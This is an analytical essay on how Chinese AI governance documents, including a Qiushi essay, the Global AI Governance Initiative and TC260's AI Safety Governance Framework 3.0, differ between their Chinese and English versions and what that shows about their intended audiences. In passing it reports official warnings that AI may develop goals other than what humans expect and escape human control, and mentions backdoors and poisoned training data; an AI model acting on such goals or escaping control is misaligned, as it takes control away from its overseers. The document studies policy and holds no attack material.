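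- in the course of an 智能爆发, AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect;
- 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险: major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear.

*Qiushi* has an English edition, but it is unconfirmed whether the journal has published this essay in English. No full or partial English version had surfaced by early December, although one could still appear, so there is no official English wording to compare with the Chinese.

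An official translator would have to choose how to translate 智能爆发. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates it as "intelligence explosion", the research term for AI that rapidly improves itself, and reports that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The usual Chinese equivalent of the research term is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 means a literal explosion, whereas 爆发 is also the ordinary word for an outbreak or a surge. The mention of AI developing its own goals favours the technical reading. "Rapid growth of intelligence" would be a defensible official translation, but it would lose most of the alarm.

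Foreign readers who know only the famous sentence also miss its context. It ends a list of dangers that includes deepfakes, AI attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that misjudge a situation. Qing Yuan concludes from the whole list that no country can manage alone, then accuses 个别国家 ("individual countries") of repeatedly imposing export controls and building exclusive clubs outside the UN.

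The remedies are modest for a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines and AI that always remains under human control, but does not call for slower development and wants industry to have room to experiment. The essay proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote *How China Views AI Risks*, considers the sentence the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The same article says some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. One sentence in a long essay is not enough to show which reading is right.

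### Is the alarm meant for foreigners?

The Qiushi essay is evidence against the common suspicion that Chinese officials express worry about AI mainly to impress foreigners. Qiushi could have sought foreign attention by releasing an English text on the same day, as the CAC did with the Initiative. Instead, its website ran the essay again in Chinese on 27 November, split into three short articles with a code for sharing them by phone. The first article repeats the survival warning word for word, though editors could easily have cut it if they thought it unsuitable for a wide domestic readership.

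The essay may still have been meant as a signal to foreign readers, even without a translation. It came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and *Qiushi*'s editors surely know that foreign analysts read the journal closely. But the second run came eight days after the meeting, which would have been late for such a signal.

Other evidence points to a domestic readership. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of the expert warnings it collected are in Chinese on local platforms, and many come from events with only Chinese audiences and no promotion in English. It concedes that some experts may speak up to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. The Chinese press also covers foreign warnings. In September, Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated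 by Cowhig in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). In October, The Paper interviewed the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe under a headline asking what to do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). Miailhe added that many countries know little about China's work on AI governance.

Xi seems to have first given his warnings in closed meetings. In *Forum*, a DigiChina discussion of his July 2026 speech, Arcesati says Xi's richest remarks on AI used to come at Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. At one of these sessions in January, Xi warned about future technologies in general, months before he warned publicly about losing control of AI. *Qiushi* published the January speech in June. In the same discussion, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives the most plausible reason to suspect that the warnings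 are aimed at foreign audiences. Lu says that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show those audiences that it shares their concerns. That would explain why Beijing has made its message more prominent abroad, but not why Xi had already given a warning at a domestic meeting.

In September 2026, China's message to foreign audiences was calmer than its domestic one. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks from AI. They include a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

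The foreign ministry was rejecting a slowdown, which didn't require it to deny the danger, so the contrast isn't clear-cut. Chen's worry also differs somewhat from that of Western researchers. *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, a 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. Much of the alarm within China is about political stability, but a foreigner who saw "risk" in a summary could easily think it meant something else.

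### Cost, caution and ordinary practice

Most governments translate selectively, so China could leave these texts untranslated without intending to keep foreigners uninformed. American agencies don't routinely publish their rules in Chinese, and a company that wants to sell in either country hires a local lawyer.

Translation costs must explain part of the pattern, because China issues many AI rules and standards, revises them often, and has few senior translators to finalize the English. But cost can't explain TC260's choices. The committee paid for more than 80 pages of English in Framework 3.0, but apparently not for an English explanation of its ethics guideline that fills about two pages in SESEC's version.

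Legal caution is a better explanation. If a regulator published an official translation of a binding rule, a foreign company might rely on the English and complain when an inspector applied the Chinese. SESEC can avoid this problem with a disclaimer, but a regulator that published conflicting versions would look careless at best. This would explain why none of the seven texts with official English is binding. It doesn't explain why the ethics guideline has no official English version, since the guideline is only a set of principles.

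Sometimes a text reaches English because someone connected to it wants it translated. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared on the theory page of People's Daily on 20 August, and a Fudan University centre published it in English two days later. Its cooperative theme suits foreign readers, but Xue Lan also sits on the centre's advisory board, which is reason enough for the centre to promote it. The *Qiushi* essay may have had no such sponsor. A more optimistic *Qiushi* article from May, in which CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui surveys frontier AI and the competition over it, also reached English through Sinocism.

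Concealment is hardest to rule out as the reason the content-security standards have no official English version, because they are the texts most likely to embarrass China abroad. Yet TC260 kept equally political terms in the English version of its Framework. The final standard on generative AI services would be a fairer test, since China's rules already provide for foreign-language versions of national standards. If an official English edition kept the political content, that would be strong evidence against concealment.

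## What do the differences show about the intended audiences?

Translators probably made a few of the changes with foreign readers in mind, but most of the differences have more ordinary causes, and some work against China's interests. Wording is weaker evidence of the intended audience than where a state body released its English text and how Chinese state media presented the same document to different readers.

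### Four explanations and their tests

When an English version is milder than the Chinese or lacks a clause, a translator or official may have changed it on purpose to suit foreign readers. The translator may instead have followed house style (an institution's approved translations and habits) or worked from a different Chinese draft. Somebody may also have made a mistake or run out of time. The table lists the evidence that would favour or weaken each explanation.

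| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring for foreigners | Most changes run in one direction, suit the issuer and fall in sensitive passages | Some changes hurt the issuer, or equally blunt phrases survive nearby |
| House style | The same English for the same Chinese across documents, whether or not it helps China | The translator abandons an approved equivalent |
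| Error or haste | The change serves nobody, one term has several translations, or a later edition corrects it | The English is fluent and departs from an easy, familiar equivalent |
| A different draft | Every early copy has the same gap, or an earlier Chinese text matches the English | The translator demonstrably had the final Chinese text |

Whether the official English seems softer or harsher than the Chinese depends on the literal translation used for comparison. If that translation is too harsh, the official English will look soft. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, describes a 2025 study by the American think tank RAND that found overly harsh translations by prominent China specialists. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, had translated *xianshouqi*, a board-game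 term for the first move, as "offensive moves". RAND's analysts preferred "taking the initiative". Anyone who started from Doshi's version would think a translator who wrote "taking the initiative" had softened the text.

Even with neutral glosses, the direction of a change can be unclear. Of the twelve changes in the Initiative that have a direction, nine soften its tone, but only six narrow its scope.

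A repeated difference is useful evidence about the intended audience only when the translations are independent. If ten offices post the same file, it counts as one translation. Wording first chosen for foreign readers can also become house style. Somebody chose "shared future" over "common destiny" because it sounded better to foreigners, but a translator who uses the phrase today is probably just following the list of approved terms.

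An issuer that corrects a phrase presumably didn't want it. Failing to correct a phrase is much weaker evidence of what the issuer wanted. For example, the English Initiative still had a misplaced Chinese comma two years later, which was surely not deliberate.

### Where tailoring fits best

Three changes are hard to explain unless someone was thinking about foreign readers. In the first, the English Initiative twice omits "maliciously" from its complaints about other states. The omissions occur in consecutive sentences, so they may well reflect one decision and shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. TC260 kept the word in the Framework, so any habit of tact belongs to the foreign ministry and not to the whole party-state.

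Another case is Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026, where "equal weight to development and safety" became "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" in the English version. The translator did not use the phrase's established English equivalent, which is evidence against house style as the explanation. A mistake is also unlikely, because the English sentence is fluent.

The clearest sign of an intended audience is in the 2025 company commitments, where the companies want society's trust in the Chinese version and the international community's trust in the English one. But a state think tank and its partners issued that text, so it is weak evidence about how ministries translate.

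All three changes would make it easier for a Western government to work with China, because they make China sound less hostile or more careful about AI. But someone pursuing that aim consistently would have caught other phrases too. In the same speech, the "bottom line" on safety became a vaguer "line of security". In the Initiative, the "fate" of humankind became its "future", and TC260 put escape from human control under a heading about "secondary" risks. Translators or editors seem to have tailored individual phrases wherever they noticed a problem.

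House style accounts for more of the differences, including the use of "safety" throughout the Framework's headings. It also explains some of the confusion in state media, where each outlet has its own habits and nobody gains from the variation. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, used the official English title of version 2.0 but credited it with promoting consensus on "AI security, ethics, and regulation". The newsletter Geopolitechs translated what looks like the same phrase in the regulator's announcement as "AI safety, ethics, and governance".

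Error is the best explanation for "managment", for the switch between "secondary" and "derivative", and for "efficient" where the Chinese has "effective". "Social security" falls between error and house style. It is a mistake, but translators at two institutions made it, probably because both translated the Chinese word for word.

### Changes that work against China's interests

The English version omits the jurisdiction clause, which would have reassured foreign governments, so officials probably did not edit the English to make China look good.

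Officials adapting the English for foreign readers would also have kept the claim that countries already have equal rights to AI, because it supports China's case against export controls. If they were editing for tone, they would have changed the document's only "must" before changing adverbs.

These cases don't rule out tailoring elsewhere. They do count against a single, careful reviewer who weighed every phrase for its diplomatic effect.

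The jurisdiction clause is also the only difference that a different draft could plausibly explain. The clause is missing from the official English copies, as the test requires, but they all seem to come from one translation. An earlier Chinese draft without the clause would settle the matter. Without such a draft, it is at least as likely that the clause was cut for style or to avoid an awkward "we".

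### The Chinese text has an audience too

Bell (2022) argues that the English versions of statements by China's foreign ministry can be more candid than the Chinese, the reverse of what comparisons like these tend to assume. The ministry directs its Chinese statements more towards readers at home and writes them partly to protect the leadership's image. That aim shapes the English versions less, so they may be closer in tone and substance to what Chinese diplomats told the other side.

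The January 2025 call between Wang Yi and Marco Rubio shows how the Chinese and English versions could be written for different audiences. Pearls and Irritations presumes that the ministry aimed the Chinese account, with its stern idiom, at a domestic audience. Chinese readers would like to see their foreign minister lecture an American. If Wang was milder on the phone, the English account is more accurate, and Rubio was right that there had been no warning. But Wang may have given a real warning that the translator softened, and only a transcript could show which happened.

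Bell's argument needs some adjustment for AI texts. An account of a phone call describes an event, so one version can be more accurate than the other, but the Initiative doesn't report a conversation. For foreign governments, the English text is the diplomatic message, because China's ambassador filed that version at the United Nations. A diplomat who wants to know what China told the UN should therefore rely on the English, though the Chinese is probably the better guide to what officials in Beijing will act on.

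The drafters may have put the word "maliciously," which the ministry removed from the English, in the Chinese partly to show readers at home that the government stands up to Washington. If so, it was the Chinese version that was tailored to its audience.

The argument works less well for the Framework, since TC260 is a standards committee and seldom needs to make the foreign minister look tough. But its preface still includes some political display. It mentions the four "questions of the era" from Xi's speech without listing them, which is no use to an engineer but shows a superior that the drafters have studied the speech. Bell advises foreign readers who meet convoluted or preachy English to look for the core message, because the translator may have carried over language meant for the party's image at home.

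### Is the Framework meant for foreigners?

The intended audience affects how seriously to take the Framework's warnings. Sheehan and Singer, writing in October 2025 after the release of version 2.0, argue that a text written mainly for an international audience should be read as part of China's AI diplomacy. If the main audience is domestic, the text is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe and to become standards and rules.

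Some evidence suggests a foreign audience. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Framework both came with an official English translation. TC260 also tied the Framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative and called for some international cooperation, such as sharing information on emerging AI threats. In its introduction to the English version of 1.0, TC260 says it wants to promote consensus among "governments, international organizations, companies, research institutes, civil organizations, and individuals". This list is too broad to help much in identifying the main reader.

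Sheehan and Singer think the evidence for a domestic audience is stronger. The CAC released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. China instead launched an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN meetings, which encouraged other countries to copy its way of spreading AI through the economy.

The Framework has also led to Chinese standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is primarily domestic. They think it lets China lead by example abroad but doesn't prepare for any particular agreement.

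The standards are the strongest evidence here because they show who acted on the text. The choice of event is weaker evidence, because Cybersecurity Week is held every September and a committee with a yearly slot there may never consider launching the document anywhere else.

A document can also have both domestic and foreign audiences. In *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, the European standards office SESEC called version 1.0 of the framework a "neutral and highly adaptable tool" that would suit international adoption, and expected new Chinese standards largely to follow it. Geopolitechs saw a move from "a domestic focus to an international presence" between versions 1.0 and 2.0, partly because 2.0 calls for global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS and other bodies.

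The way the CAC distributed the English text supports Sheehan and Singer, although they don't mention it. For versions 1.0 and 2.0, the CAC attached the English to the end of a Chinese announcement on its website. A foreign official who can't read Chinese would need somebody to point it out. China distributed the Initiative differently, through the foreign ministry's English site, a consulate and the UN.

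### The release of version 3.0

Version 3.0 also looks aimed at a domestic audience by most of the same tests. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, a provincial capital. Xi's visit to Washington eleven days later would have been a much better occasion to release a text meant to impress Americans.

Two days after the release, People's Daily ran a short notice on page 6, with almost the same wording as the regulator's announcement. A party-building website under the Central Propaganda Department reposted it for party members. Neither the notice nor the announcement Xinhua carried mentions that the Framework has an English version, although English takes up more than half of the file.

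The 2026 announcement was also less international than the one for version 2.0 a year earlier. In that earlier text, the regulator wrote that version 1.0 had attracted attention "at home and abroad" (in Geopolitechs' translation), and an official added that version 2.0 would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and share the benefits of AI worldwide. The 2026 announcement says only that the earlier versions 受到各界广泛关注, "received wide attention from all circles", and has no passage on cooperation with other countries.

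The Framework itself moved in the other direction, and version 3.0 has more for foreign readers than its announcement suggests. In the Chinese text, TC260 wants a global governance framework with broad consensus 早日 ("at an early date") and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for achieving it. TC260 also wants consensus norms for catastrophic risks, which would require agreement between countries.

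Most of its pages are still for people who build and run AI systems. Going by the page numbers in the Chinese contents list, the section on deepening consensus takes up about one page. The guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI and the appendix on managing the risks of AI agents take up about nine pages each.

TC260 translated all of these sections. A diplomat would need only the preface and principles, so the committee presumably also wanted companies and technical specialists to be able to use the English version.

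Overall, the release supports Sheehan and Singer's conclusion. The main audience is domestic, but that doesn't make every line sincere, because officials also write for their superiors. A warning about catastrophe may be there because Xi had raised loss of control in July. A standard with tests that companies must pass would be better evidence of real concern, as the labelling standards were for version 1.0.

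The foreign ministry addressed foreigners directly on the day TC260 released version 3.0, when spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to an essay on AI's risks by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic. Amodei had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global governance.

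A day later, Guo sounded much closer to the Framework. *China Calls for Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the spokesperson called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said the UN should play the main role. Preventing loss of control is also the Framework's fifth principle. The ministry gave foreigners both a rebuke and a safety message within two days, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge what China was telling the world.

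### What state media tell each audience

Chinese state media put cooperation near the front when they present the Framework in English and duties when they present it in Chinese, though the content differs less than the headlines do.

Three weeks after the release of version 2.0, Science and Technology Daily published an English article headlined *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). It presents the Framework as a sign of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation and to sharing AI's benefits. This message was not simply invented for foreigners, since most of it closely follows the regulator's Chinese announcement, where the same ideas come near the end, in an official's comments.

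Lin did make some changes. The announcement says that the Framework deepens consensus, while the article says "global consensus". The article also adds the "equitable distribution of development opportunities worldwide", which is likely to appeal to poorer countries. It names "the Chinese government" as the drafter, where the announcement names a national computer emergency centre working with research institutes and companies. China Daily's editors made the same substitution for version 3.0. The change makes a technical document look like national policy, though journalists may simply have wanted a familiar name, since few foreign readers have heard of either body.

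The Chinese coverage of 3.0 begins with what needs to be done. China Central Television (CCTV) explains that companies must build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. An official from the CAC's data centre complains that regular tests for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components are still lacking. A researcher from one of the drafting bodies describes three layers of checks, by the company, an outside assessor and the regulator. The coverage ends with international exchange and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

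China Daily published English excerpts from a CCTV interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, so the two versions can be compared more closely. The last part of the Chinese text, as reprinted by 华侨网, is about the United States. The interviewer says that heads of American technology companies want to slow down AI and have called China's lead a risk to American national security. Wen calls this argument 片面 ("one-sided") and says that China, as a 负责任的大国 ("responsible big country"), applies its safety yardstick to the whole world and not only at home.

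China Daily leaves out the question and the answer. It keeps the next passage, in which Wen calls for major countries to trust and learn from one another, so English readers see the appeal for trust but not the quarrel that prompted it. The omission fits well with tailoring for foreign readers, because the missing passage attacks an American argument and makes the kind of claim to big-power status that some Chinese translators advise against making to foreigners.

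Two days earlier, though, the foreign ministry had posted its own reply to the same American claim on X, in English, so China was plainly willing to have this argument in front of foreigners. The newspaper also labels its text as excerpts, and an editor who wanted a short piece about the Framework had good reason to cut a digression on American companies. The omission shows how one newspaper presented the interview, and it would be wrong to infer that higher authorities ordered the cut.

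Whether readers saw the argument with the United States depended more on their language than on their country. 华侨网 is based in Canada, so many of its readers live abroad, and they received the full rebuttal. A Hangzhou news site ran the interview for readers in China, crediting CCTV's app.

English articles sometimes repeat arguments that experts first made to Chinese readers. In Jiang's China Daily feature on version 2.0, the law professor Hong Yanqing says the Framework's approach to labelling AI content is in line with American and European practice. Hong calls this a sign of China's openness and describes the Framework as a "China solution". The remarks come from a commentary, apparently the Chinese-language explainer that Sheehan and Singer also cite. If so, Hong had also told Chinese readers that China was aligning itself with international norms, perhaps because that message makes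 new duties easier for companies to accept.

### Three kinds of foreign reader

Foreign readers want different things from these texts. Western governments care most about whether China shares their worries about advanced AI and how openly it attacks their export controls. The softer accusations in the Initiative and the extra emphasis on safety in Xi's speech suit these readers best. Lim describes Beijing's aim as an equal role in setting international AI standards. A government with that aim has reason to sound cooperative.

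But large Western governments employ people who read Chinese, so a missing adverb is unlikely to deceive them. Pearls and Irritations reports that a WeChat account on translation, written mainly by a translator at China's state foreign-language publisher, has warned that official versions are no longer the absolute authority. Other people's translations increasingly shape how foreigners see Chinese political language. Softer English aimed at Washington therefore makes more sense as courtesy, or as a line for journalists to quote, than as concealment.

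Developing countries have more to gain from the Initiative's promises on sovereignty, equal rights and assistance. Many of them will buy Chinese AI and have few officials who can check the Chinese text. The English omits the jurisdiction clause and weakens the claim to equal rights, which are the differences that concern these countries most, so any attempt to tailor the text for them was done badly.

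State media give these countries more attention, in English and other languages. The state broadcaster announced version 3.0 in Serbian on the day of its release (CRI's *Kina predstavila Okvir za upravljanje bezbednošću veštačke inteligencije 3.0* (2026)). The broadcaster's site offers more than 40 languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Bengali. The Serbian headline uses *bezbednost*, which, like the Chinese 安全, covers both safety and security, so the translator did not have to choose between the two, a choice that causes much trouble in English.

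Standards bodies and companies probably use the English version of the Framework most. SESEC tells European readers where to find each edition and what has changed, noting that version 2.0 added recommendations for every stage of an AI system's life (SESEC). The law firm Haynes Boone wrote about version 1.0 for companies and compared it with the AI risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary.

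Inconsistent terms matter far more to these readers than diplomatic tone does. A compliance officer can ignore the omission of the word "maliciously" but may lose time working out whether "secondary" and "derivative" risks are the same thing.
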